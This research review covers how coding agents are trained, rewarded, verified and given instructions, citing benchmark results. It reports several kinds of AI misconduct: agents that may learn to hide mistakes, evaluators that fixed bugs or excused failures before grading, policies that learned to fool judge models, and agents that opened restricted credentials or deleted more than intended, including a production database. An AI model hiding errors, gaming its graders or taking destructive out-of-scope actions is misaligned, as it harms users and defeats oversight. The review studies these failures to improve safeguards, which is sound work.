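The quantity $r$ measures how much more likely the model being trained ($\pi_\theta$) is to write the tokens $y_t$ of a response than the starting model ($\pi_{\text{ref}}$) is. Training raises $r$ for responses users liked and lowers it for those they rejected. Responses with neutral reactions serve as ordinary examples to imitate.

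Training with Span-KTO instead of imitating everything in the sessions raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8% and on an internal benchmark from 14.8% to 28.1%. Ignoring the rejected responses lowered the average on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, so even responses that users disliked contained useful material. The model trained with Span-KTO also wasted less effort and explained its problems more clearly on tasks it failed.

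Users can react only to what they notice. If an agent reports that it deleted twelve log files but doesn't mention that it also deleted the settings file, the user will probably move on. They may complain days later, in another conversation, when a program fails to start. Training on immediate reactions could therefore favour an agent that doesn't mention its mistakes. The engineers in this study were experts reviewing work in their own field, and less experienced users would miss more.

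### Sending an agent to inspect the work

When a specification describes a whole program but leaves most of the design open, no fixed set of tests will fit every valid solution. The Qwen Team gave another agent the specification and the finished code to evaluate. The agent turned the specification into a checklist, tested the program against it, and reported the share of items passed and an overall score out of 10.

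The team tested the evaluator's reliability on 104 projects that already had test suites. They collected up to four versions of each project, written by various models, and checked whether the evaluator picked the one that did best on the tests. At first, the evaluator often read the code without running anything. Later versions of the evaluator tested individual functions but never the whole program, so they missed faults that stopped it from starting. Some fixed bugs before grading the work, ran tests the builder had left behind, or argued that a failure was acceptable.

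Better instructions raised the share of correct picks from 57.9% to 67.4%, but a longer list of rules and prohibitions lowered it to 59.6%. The best evaluator model, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 70.4%. Picking the best of four programs is easier than deciding whether a program is good enough. Programs that Opus marked 8 or higher, which was supposed to mean acceptable, averaged only 0.615 out of 1 on the tests. Some may have been better than their scores suggest, because the original tests can also reject valid designs.

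The Qwen Team recommend the overall mark over the share of checklist items passed because it matched the test results more closely. But in their own comparison of five sets of instructions, the overall mark did so only for the last two.

Selecting training examples by the evaluator's approval had a modest effect. A model that initially scored 11.41 reached 23.52 when trained on 9,139 approved examples and 21.61 when trained on the same number of random ones. Training on all 19,050 examples gave 24.75. Most of the improvement therefore came from having examples at all, and selection by the evaluator is most useful when a developer can't get more of them.

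### Letting the model grade itself

A developer can also reward agreement among the policy's own attempts, without any outside judge. In *majority voting*, the policy answers a question several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and every attempt that matches it gets the reward.

Rewarding attempts that match the most common answer can work even when that answer is often wrong. Suppose two of eight attempts answer 14, the other six give six different answers, and none is correct. The majority label, 14, is wrong, but only two attempts are wrongly rewarded, and the other six correctly receive nothing. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which only 37% of majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

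The trouble comes with repetition. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate how far one round of training could raise the probability $p$ of the majority answer:

$$p' = \frac{p \, e^{1/\beta}}{p \, e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model. With $\beta = 1$, a majority answer that starts at 40% could rise to 64% and then to 83%. Real updates cover only part of this distance, but they go in the same direction. The formula contains nothing about whether the answer is right. Training makes the model more certain of what it already tended to say.

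In their experiments, a small Qwen model trained by majority vote on about 17,000 mathematics problems at first matched or beat the same model trained with correct answers. Its accuracy then fell while its reward kept rising. Nearly all the runs eventually deteriorated, across five kinds of self-generated reward and many training settings. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, and rewarding low uncertainty at each token produced repetition.

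In tests by He and colleagues, training on 128 problems or fewer stayed stable for all 600 steps, perhaps because the model learned those cases without changing its general behaviour much. Self-generated rewards may therefore suit brief training on a small set of problems. They are riskier for agents that act. If most attempts at the log-file task measure age by creation date when the user meant the last edit, majority voting will make the policy more likely to delete the wrong files.

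A small amount of outside evidence can help a lot. In *JURY-RL* (2026), the majority answer earns a reward only if Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies a proof of it. Otherwise, the method discards that answer and substitutes a reward that averages zero. Only one answer per problem needs a proof. Gupta and Joshi report that the method matched training with correct answers for three models. One model averaged 35.40 across nine benchmarks with JURY-RL and 35.56 with correct answers. In another study they describe, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers selected the problems rather than drawing them at random. These results come mainly from mathematics, where a short final answer makes voting and checking easy.

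### Does verification have to improve along with the agent?

The Qwen Team conclude that developers must keep rebuilding their verifiers as agents improve, partly because of reward hacking and partly because a judge designed for weak work may give every strong attempt the same high score, which leaves GRPO with no differences in score to learn from.

Stronger models also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model verifier without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. No model was being trained against this verifier, so hacking doesn't explain the decline. Zhu and Cai find that the evidence that agents can act in more places is stronger than the evidence that anyone can independently verify what they do there.

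Replacing the judge with a newer model may not be enough, because different models miss some of the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that the errors of nine leading judges overlap so much that together they count as about two independent votes. In another experiment, policies trained against reasoning-model judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger judge meant to expose hacking. The Qwen Team used the same model to write their training programs and evaluate them, which makes shared mistakes likely.

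The Qwen Team also cite Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no general procedure can decide a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every possible program. This supports their claim less than it seems to, because the theorem doesn't rule out proving a particular program correct and applies just as much to programs written by weak agents.

Formal proof is the best candidate for a standard that can stay fixed. A sound proof checker rejects an invalid proof however clever its author is, so it doesn't have to improve when the agent does. But it certifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and someone has to make sure that the statement expresses what the user wanted. For the log-file task, a developer might write

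$$\forall f \in D_{\text{after}} : \mathrm{age}(f) \le 30 \text{ days}$$

which says that every file left in the directory is at most 30 days old. An agent that empties the directory satisfies this perfectly, because there are no files left to violate it. The developer could add that every other file must remain unchanged, but the proof would still not cover an old log that the company needs for a lawsuit.

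Work by specialists also has such gaps. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five benchmarks for formal proof that reported 4,833 problems, including statements that were trivially true and statements that nobody could prove. Automatic translation into formal language adds further errors. In *JURY-RL*, only 84.5% of the answers that passed the proof check were correct.

Human reviewers can recognize problems that nobody wrote down, but they are slow, and appearances can mislead them. The Qwen Team found that human reviewers tended to prefer web pages that looked impressive but didn't work, until the reviewers had a rubric to follow.

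The claim that verifiers must keep improving is convincing for model judges and rubrics, but not for exact checks. A comparison of file fingerprints doesn't become less accurate when the agent gets smarter, provided the agent can't alter the stored fingerprints. The list of things to check may still need revision, because stronger agents find more gaps in it.

People can help with that revision without inspecting every run. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training, and people could do this on a random sample. If careful reviewers found no bad work among 300 accepted results, the true share of bad work among accepted results would probably be below 1%. That would be reassuring for web pages, but a sample of this size would probably not reveal that an agent destroys important files once in 10,000 runs.

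## What do agents do when part of the task is left unsaid?

Most instructions leave something out, often because the user thinks it is obvious. The effect depends on what is missing. The log-file task has a goal, a context and a constraint, and omitting each should cause a different kind of failure.

A user who leaves out the goal might write, "This directory contains log files, some of them older than 30 days. Change nothing else." The agent could delete the old files, compress them or list them. It will rarely finish the intended job, whether it guesses or stops to ask.

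Without the context, the instruction might be "Delete the old log files, change nothing else, and report how many you deleted." The agent has been told what to do, but it has to search the machine for the right directory and decide what counts as old. This will probably take more work and sometimes lead the agent to delete the wrong files.

Without the constraint, the user asks the agent only to remove the old logs and give a count. The agent can still finish the task, and it will probably leave the settings file alone because it has no reason to touch it. The omission becomes dangerous when the easiest way to reach the goal damages something the user wanted to protect, for example if one command empties the directory and removing only the old files takes ten.

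### Gaps in the goal, the context and the constraints

Huang and colleagues tested all three kinds of gap in AM-BENCH. They wrote six incomplete versions of each of their 48 tasks, two each for the goal, the context and the constraints. In each pair, one version was ambiguous and the other left out key information. One complete instruction was to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The version with an ambiguous goal asked for "a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with no goal gave only the file's location and some restrictions.

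Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses. Including the complete versions, this made 48 × 7 × 20 × 3 = 20,160 runs. Each run had a five-minute limit, and nobody replied if the agent asked a question.

| Instructions | Completion (%) | Compliance (%) | Success (%) | Tokens per run (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | 106.9 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 126.7 |
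| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 119.5 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 181.1 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 166.0 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 125.9 |
| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 138.1 |

Unclear goals reduced task completion the most. When the goal was missing, agents followed the constraints but left the task unfinished in 80.0% of runs. Unclear context also cut completion sharply and raised token use by about 62%, probably because agents compared possible sources. In a closer look at one pairing, the model GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness, the agent consulted misleading sources in 75.3% of runs with ambiguous context, compared with 1.2% of runs with complete instructions.

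Leaving constraints unstated had almost no effect on how often agents finished the task, but no run succeeded, because every run that finished had broken a constraint. Another 17.8% of runs broke a constraint without finishing.

An agent's success rate on complete tasks poorly predicted how well it did when information was missing. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on the complete tasks and the two lowest on the incomplete ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro came last on the complete tasks but first when the goal was missing. Success was also inconsistent across attempts. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the best model on the incomplete tasks, succeeded at least once in three attempts on 39.9% of them, but succeeded in all three on only 11.0%.

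### What the fall in compliance measures

The drop in compliance when constraints were missing shows how much compliance had depended on the written limits, and how rarely agents worked out those limits for themselves. It doesn't show that agents disobeyed, because Huang and colleagues scored every version against the complete specification, including limits they had withheld from the agent.

The tasks also gave agents a reason to cross the limits. In one, the agent had to find meeting times for a customer review. One of its tools returned a "validation packet" containing protected credentials. The complete instructions prohibited opening it, and the tool's description included a warning that it was "not needed". The version without the constraint omitted that warning. In that version, the agent was also instructed to use any readiness or validation material that appeared useful, so opening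 the packet was arguably following instructions.

In that task, the researchers replaced a prohibition with something close to permission. Their guidelines for writing the incomplete versions allowed the same in other tasks. Compliance might fall less if a user forgot to mention a limit but said nothing to encourage crossing it.

The ambiguous version of the scheduling task is a fairer test because its prompt still prohibited retrieving clearly secret material. However, the tool descriptions in this version also presented the restricted material as part of the final submission. Across all the tasks, compliance with ambiguous constraints was 46.6%.

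Users would have trouble noticing these breaches. DeepSeek V4 Pro ran a task about website access logs twelve times, sometimes with complete instructions and sometimes with ambiguous constraints. It produced the same report every time, but broke an access rule in five of the runs.

### Wrong targets and excessive actions

In AM-BENCH, most breaches consisted of opening something restricted. Agents that run live software systems can do more lasting damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 incident at PocketOS, which provided software that car-rental businesses relied on. An agent reportedly working on a test system deleted the company's production database and its backups.

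Ji and colleagues built 69 tasks from documented incidents, security flaws and the known behaviour of tools. The tasks involve routine operations such as deleting an old code branch or restarting a service. For each task, the researchers kept the system and the correct action the same and varied only the instruction, along three axes:

- *Intent clarity* is how plainly the instruction states the action. It has four levels.
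- *Target certainty* is how precisely the instruction identifies the object, from a unique name to a phrase such as "the old one". It also has four levels.
- *Blast radius* is how far a mistake would spread. It has two levels, a contained system and a shared or production system.

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions of each task and 2,208 in total. A program compared the state of the system before and after each run. It recorded a wrong target if the agent had acted on anything other than the intended object, and excessive scope if the action was broader or more destructive than necessary, even on the right object.

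The researchers tested five combinations of model and harness, all without human approval of individual actions. Agents acted on a wrong target in 13.1% to 31.8% of runs and exceeded the intended scope in 24.9% to 44.4%. They did at least one of these in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. Ji and colleagues emphasize a higher range, 55.8% to 67.8%, which counts only the runs in which the agent acted. The next table also covers only those runs and combines all five combinations:

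| Instruction | Correct action only (%) | Wrong target (%) | Excessive scope (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target named uniquely | 67.9 | 9.6 | 31.4 |
| Target least certain | 8.6 | 75.1 | 87.0 |
| Intent fully stated | 50.9 | 31.9 | 47.3 |
| Intent least clear | 29.4 | 50.4 | 66.3 |
| Contained system | 42.4 | 37.3 | 54.9 |
| Shared or production system | 43.0 | 37.6 | 54.3 |

Agents did far worse when the target was uncertain than when the intent was unclear. Some of this was unavoidable, since no agent can reliably pick the right branch when several fit the description. But agents could have declined to act, and they still acted in 59.5% of runs when the target was least certain, compared with 70.9% when the instruction named it uniquely.

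The amount of possible damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared or production ones, and the difference was small for all five combinations. This axis had only two levels, which made it a weaker test than the other two, and only the wording conveyed the danger.

How often agents exceeded the scope also depended on the type of work. They did so in 14.4% of runs on issue tracking and similar work, 59.8% on deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% on infrastructure settings. A change to an infrastructure setting can affect much more than the item the user named. Two of the three models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, are small, so stronger agents might make fewer of these mistakes.

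### When the agent can ask a user

Agents in these two experiments had to guess or stop, because nobody would answer them. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much agents recover when someone does. Their method turns a complete task into an incomplete one:

1. A language model divides the instructions into pieces of information, such as a file name or a spending limit. It scores each piece from 0 to 1 for *criticality*, the harm a wrong value would do, and *guessability*, how easily an agent could work out the right one.
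2. It gives each piece a priority of criticality × (1 − guessability), then deletes one or two pieces or replaces them with vaguer words. The name of an essential input file that the agent could find by listing a directory might score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.
3. Agents attempt the new version several times. The missing piece counts as critical if they always fail, and as harmless if they always succeed.

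Another check removes versions that have become a different but valid task. For example, deleting the ages from "find all users aged 18 to 34" leaves "find all users", and an agent that returns every user has followed the new instruction correctly.

Pu and colleagues produced 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three benchmarks. They then gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user, a language model that had the original instructions but answered only questions about the deleted information. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents solved at least once in three attempts, averaged over the models:

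| Benchmark | Complete | Incomplete, no user | Incomplete, with user |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using software tools) | 96 | 44 | 73 |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66 | 30 | 37 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (repairing software) | 91 | 73 | 79 |

The size of the losses partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. Half of the MCP-Atlas versions, for instance, were ones that agents had failed in every trial. The share of the loss that agents recovered when they could ask questions is more informative. It was 56% on MCP-Atlas, 33% on SWE-Bench Pro and 19% on TheAgentCompany.

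Some models recovered little because they rarely asked questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and rose from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%. But asking often didn't guarantee a large gain. On TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs and improved by only 6.5 points.

### Is vague wording worse than saying nothing?

Pu and colleagues also compared ways of removing the same information. Gemini 3 Flash solved 29.6% of the incomplete office tasks at least once in three attempts when the information was deleted, and 19.2% when it was replaced with vague words. The researchers suggest that an agent may notice when information is missing, but that a vague phrase like "the file" leads it to make a confident but wrong assumption. The AM-BENCH results seem to contradict this, since missing information lowered success more than ambiguity did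 for goals, context and constraints.

The two experiments differ, however, in how much information each version left out. In *LHAW*, the deleted and vague versions lost the same fact. One complete instruction asked for header cells in sky blue and gave the exact colour code. The deleted version said only to change the background colour, and the vague one asked for "a specific shade of blue", so neither contained the code. In AM-BENCH, the missing versions often lost more than the ambiguous ones. In a sales-report task, for example, the version with ambiguous context still named the tool for submitting the report and the files it would create, and the version with missing context didn't.

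AM-BENCH therefore mainly shows that losing more information does more harm. *LHAW* comes closer to testing whether stating a fact vaguely is worse than leaving it out, but its evidence comes from one model and 13 original tasks.

AM-BENCH supports the idea that agents are more likely to notice an obvious gap, at least when the goal is missing. Huang and colleagues recorded how often agents asked for information, then estimated how well the agents would have performed if their questions had been answered. For each run in which an agent asked, they replaced the run's result with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task.

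| Instructions | Runs with a question (%) | Actual success (%) | Estimated success with answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 31.8 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 15.6 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 5.8 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Constraint missing | 4.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

If users had answered their questions, agents would have done better when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the user supplies everything missing and that the agent did no harm before asking. Still, a user who doesn't know which directory holds the logs would probably do better to say so than to write "the usual directory".

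### When a question is worth the interruption

Questions take up the user's time and hold up the work. A simple rule is to ask when

$$p \cdot L > c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, $L$ is the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and $c$ is the cost of the question. The rule assumes that the answer would settle the matter.

Suppose an agent is 90% sure that the "age" of a log file means the time since its last edit. If a wrong guess would take an hour to repair from a backup, the expected loss is six minutes, so it is worth spending one minute to ask. If the user only wants a list of files, which would take two minutes to redo, the expected loss is twelve seconds and the agent should go ahead. If there is no backup and the files would take a week to reconstruct, the agent should ask even if it is 99% sure.

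By this rule, agents should ask much more often when mistakes would do more harm, but Ji and colleagues found only a weak tendency to do so. Claude Haiku 4.5 in the Claude Code harness asked in 42.0% of runs on contained systems and 47.1% of runs on shared or production ones.

Agents adjust how many questions they ask when told how much a question would burden the user. In one of Pu and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on incomplete MCP-Atlas tasks and was given different descriptions of the user. When told that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions over 300 runs, and its score for partial progress was 16.7 points higher than without a user. With no description, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When told that the user was waiting to help and that it should not guess, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. Those 80 additional questions added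 only 2.3 points, so a moderate number of questions was enough for most of the benefit.

### Which missing facts matter most

Agents can also avoid wasting questions by asking for the facts that help most. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this in software repair with bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. When they removed different kinds of information from the reports, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They estimated how much each kind contributed using Shapley values, which come from game theory and average what an item adds across different combinations of the others.

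| Kind of information | Share of total importance (%) |
|---|---|
| Error messages and other signs of the failure | 34.0 |
| Details of how to make the fix | 18.4 |
| Software versions and settings | 16.3 |
| Steps to reproduce the fault | 14.3 |
| Expected behaviour | 10.5 |
| External references | 6.5 |

Error messages may help because they often show where the program failed, which narrows the search. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the ranking is only approximate. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the facts people omit most often aren't the most useful ones. Their evidence is unclear, because their table shows error information missing from 65% of the poorest reports, while their text gives that figure for missing expected behaviour.

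The user also has to be able to answer the agent's questions. Most people can say which version of Python they use, but few could describe the order in which a program's internal components run. As the agent asked more questions, users could answer a smaller share of them, and the agent's success levelled off.

### Training agents to ask

Vijayvargiya and colleagues turned these findings into a reward. They first trained Qwen3 8B, a small model, on 3,000 examples of clarifying questions. They then used GRPO with a reward that averaged four scores for each set of questions:

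$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(r_{\text{new}} + r_{\text{specific}} + r_{\text{answerable}} + r_{\text{relevant}})$$

The first score is the share of questions that the bug report doesn't already answer. The second penalizes repetitive questions and ones that would fit almost any report. The third is the share that the complete report could answer, and the fourth weights each question by the importance of the information it asks for. A set of questions that fails an early test gets no reward, so the model can't make up for redundant questions by scoring well on the later tests.

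In a test on 250 incomplete reports, the model asked its questions before a separate coding agent began work, and a simulated user answered them from the complete version of each report.

| Source of questions | Issues solved (%) | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | – |
| Small model, trained on examples only | 24.2 | 1.5 |
| Small model, no reward for answerability | 24.4 | 2.5 |
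| Small model, no reward for relevance | 32.0 | 2.2 |
| Small model, full training | 36.8 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5, no special training | 35.6 | 5.1 |
| None, but with the complete report | 41.6 | – |

The fully trained model recovered three quarters of the loss. It led GPT-5 by three issues, too few to matter, but asked about 40% fewer questions. Even so, the complete report contained answers to only 37% of its questions. Training with this reward takes relatively little compute because the coding agent doesn't have to attempt the repair, but the reward depends on how a judge model rates the questions.

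Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, instead measure what a question does for the result. From the same point in a task, they let the agent continue several times after asking a particular question and several times without being made to ask it. The value of question $z$ after a record $h$ is the difference between the average scores:

$$g(h, z) = Q(h, z) - V(h)$$

where $Q$ is the average after asking and $V$ the average otherwise. If an agent in the log-file task succeeds in three of four runs after asking how to measure a file's age, and in two of four otherwise, the question is worth 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. A question can be informative and still worth nothing. For example, asking which airline a traveller prefers won't help an agent choose between two flights on the same airline.

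A small controller model learns to predict these values, and the agent trains on the same runs. The researchers keep remeasuring the values because the agent needs fewer answers as it gets better at guessing, and benefits more from answers as it gets better at using them. With Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten tests across four benchmarks. Its largest lead over the next best method was 13.2 points, on a travel-planning test.

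### Why agents seldom ask about limits

In AM-BENCH, agents asked a question in 31.8% of runs when the goal was missing, but in only 4.9% when the constraints were missing. When agents did ask about a missing constraint, an answer would have led to success in an estimated 64.8% of cases.

An agent that isn't told the goal gets stuck and may ask about it, but an agent that isn't told about a prohibition can finish the task and may never notice that anything is missing. Ji and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why the agents in their tests asked more questions as the target became less certain, but hardly more as the danger grew. An agent that sees three old branches can ask which one the user means, while an agent warned that the system is important has no particular missing fact to ask about.

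Pu and colleagues' results for what they call constraints don't contradict this, because their constraints are mostly details, such as a budget or a date range, that the agent needs to get the right answer. On MCP-Atlas, access to a user raised Claude Opus 4.5's success on tasks with missing constraints from 36.7% to 77.5%.

Training may make the problem worse. Ji and colleagues argue that rewarding completion favours agents that act over agents that hesitate. Methods that teach agents to ask could have the same weakness. If the score in CLEAT ignored a limit, asking about it would never improve the score, and the controller would learn not to ask. To prevent this, the score would have to include the limits users care about, even when the instruction leaves them out.

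The harness also affects how often agents ask for clarification. In Ji and colleagues' runs, Codex-5.1-mini asked 31.8% of the time in the Codex harness but only 10.5% in OpenCode, possibly because the Codex harness makes asking easier. But changing the harness doesn't make every model ask more often. In AM-BENCH, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 25.7% of runs with missing constraints when it used the NullClaw harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 0.7%.

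Ji and colleagues recommend requiring confirmation before any broad or irreversible action. This safeguard applies even when the agent doesn't notice a gap in its instructions. In the log-file task, the agent would show the user the twelve files before deleting them, and the user might recognize one that the company needs for a lawsuit. But confirmation works only if people read what they approve. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well be harmless, but people who nearly always say yes can easily stop checking.

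## How long should a specification be?

A specification is *concise* if it contains everything that affects the result, the actions the agent may take, or the test of whether the task is complete, and nothing else. A sentence should stay if deleting it might lead a sensible agent to leave a different final state, do something it shouldn't, or stop at a different point.

A short specification isn't necessarily concise. "Delete the old log files and tell me how many there were" has twelve words, but it doesn't name the directory, define "old" or rule out deleting other files, and agents rarely follow limits that nobody wrote down. A longer specification can also add nothing useful. The best evidence of this comes from the instruction files that programmers write for coding agents.

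### Instruction files for coding agents

More than 60,000 public software projects include a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that a coding agent reads before every task. It typically describes how the project is organized, how to run its tests and which conventions to follow.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They used 300 existing tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, and built 138 new ones from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such a file. They tested four agents: Sonnet 4.5 ran in the Claude Code harness, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 mini both ran in Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder ran in Qwen Code. Each agent attempted every task once without a file and once with a file that its own model had written. On the new tasks, each also made an attempt with the developers' file.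 These are averages over the four agents:

| Tasks | Instruction file | Solved (%) | Steps per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | None | 48.8 | 34.4 | $0.48 |
| SWE-bench Lite | Written by a model | 48.3 | 36.8 | $0.57 |
| New tasks | None | 59.6 | 31.2 | $0.46 |
| New tasks | Written by a model | 57.8 | 35.2 | $0.56 |
| New tasks | Written by developers | 62.0 | 34.6 | $0.55 |

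Neither kind of file changed the success rate by a statistically significant amount. The 2.4-point gain from developers' files could easily be chance (p = 0.21), but those files beat model-written ones by about four points (p = 0.038). Both kinds increased steps and cost by statistically significant amounts.

The agents generally followed the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, but project overviews didn't help them find the relevant code sooner. When the researchers removed the sections on testing from model-written files, GPT-5.2's cost on the new tasks fell from $0.47 to $0.37, while its success rate hardly changed (68.1% before and 66.7% after).

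Much of the text probably repeated what agents could read elsewhere. When Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all other documentation from the projects, model-written files raised success by 2.7% on average. A sentence that is redundant in a well-documented project can therefore be useful in one with little other documentation. File length had no clear relation to success or cost.

These experiments measured whether the code passed its tests, so they provide little evidence about instructions that limit what an agent may do. An instruction never to edit certain files could prevent damage in every run without helping the agent solve more tasks. The results are a reason to cut overviews and repetition, but not to cut prohibitions.

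Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, got a similar result in July with newer agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Claude attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, three times under each of three conditions:

| Condition | Claude Code solved (%) | Codex solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No file | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| Whole file in the prompt | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Pages to consult when needed | 55.6 | 52.9 |

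For two of the three projects, the pages held about 10 and 18 times as much text as the file, but the extra text didn't raise the success rate. Khatri estimates that any effect is below 10 percentage points for Claude and 15 for Codex. These bounds are loose, because an experiment of this size would detect a true 30-point effect only 57% of the time. In the failed runs that came closest to passing, the agents made engineering mistakes that a project guide would not have prevented.

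One sentence in the file for a project called opshin did seem to save time. It warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the whole suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file, 2.44 times with it and 1.67 times with the pages, and its runs were about a quarter shorter with either. This evidence is exploratory and comes from a handful of tasks, and Codex didn't get faster. But the warning is probably worth including, because the agent would otherwise need 20 minutes to discover the fact, and that time matters to anyone who pays for it.

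### How many instructions are too many?

A specification can contain too many instructions even if each one is useful. The IFScale benchmark (Jaroslawicz et al., 2025) asks a model to write a business report that includes 10 to 500 specified words, where each word counts as one instruction. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that the best of 20 models followed only 68% of the instructions when there were 500. When there were many instructions, most errors were omissions. With 150 to 200 instructions, models missed those near the end of the list noticeably more often than those near the beginning.

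Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint without peer review, tested newer models on short essays with 10 to 160 rules. The rules covered such things as the opening word, the number of paragraphs, and words to include or avoid. The table shows the percentage of essays that followed every rule:

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
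| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Part of this decline is expected because each added rule is another chance to fail. If a model follows each rule independently with probability $q$, it follows all $N$ rules with probability $q^N$. Sonnet 5's result with ten rules implies a $q$ of about 99.4%. At that rate, it would follow all forty rules in $0.938^4 \approx 77\%$ of essays. It did so in only 23.8%, which implies a $q$ of about 96.5%, so the model also broke individual rules more often. The task may have contributed, since fitting dozens of required words into an essay of limited length is hard for any writer.

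The effect may disappear when there are few instructions. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied the number of instructions from 2 to 12 for 14 open models and found no consistent effect, though they used only ten sets of instructions. Cutting a specification from six instructions to four would probably not make an agent follow instructions more reliably, but cutting one from eighty to twenty might.

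The position of an instruction also matters. Kutomanov (2026), in *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load*, gave seven mostly small models lists of rules for replacing words in a meaningless text. All seven followed rules further down the list less reliably. The chance of a correct replacement fell to 50% at 10 to 36 rules, depending on the model. These limits depend heavily on the method. A month earlier, Kutomanov had estimated that GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% of replacements correct, but in the later paper its accuracy was only 50% at 36 rules.

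Repeating an instruction can help when the original is far back in a long conversation. Kutomanov describes a 2024 experiment in which users added requirements over as many as 20 turns. Restating all of them at the end raised compliance by an average of 22.3 points across three models. Repetition does not serve this purpose in a three-sentence specification.

### When instructions conflict

Long specifications often come from several authors. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes how Gemini CLI merges instruction files from three levels and how several harnesses add more files when the agent opens a subdirectory. It's possible that nobody has read the combined text.

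Laddha and colleagues tested how models respond to contradictory instructions in 1,080 scenarios. When both instructions were in the same message, 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either one followed the first. When they were in separate messages, only 23% to 63% did. A keyword search found a warning or hedge in at most 2.9% of replies, so a user who accidentally gives contradictory instructions will probably not find out from the agent.

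Putting a rule in the system message, where developers usually put standing instructions, didn't reliably make models follow it. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed a policy over competing instructions less often when it came first in the system message than when the same text was in a labelled user message. The system message also contained the tool descriptions, which may have contributed to this difference. Most of the instructions were single lines, and the experiments didn't include commercial models.

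Developers could instead number their instructions by priority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 853 tasks with up to 12 priority levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the early-2026 models tested, solved 42.7%. When the number of instructions the agent had to satisfy stayed constant, going from no conflicts with lower-priority instructions to as many as 11 lowered accuracy by 6.8 to 24.1 points. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the coding tasks from 15.5% to 60.9%, but removing a contradiction is still safer than asking the agent to resolve it.

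### The case for detailed specifications

In *spec-driven development*, a person or an agent writes down the requirements, a plan and a list of tasks before anyone writes code. This reveals disagreements while they are still easy to resolve and leaves a record of what the software was supposed to do.

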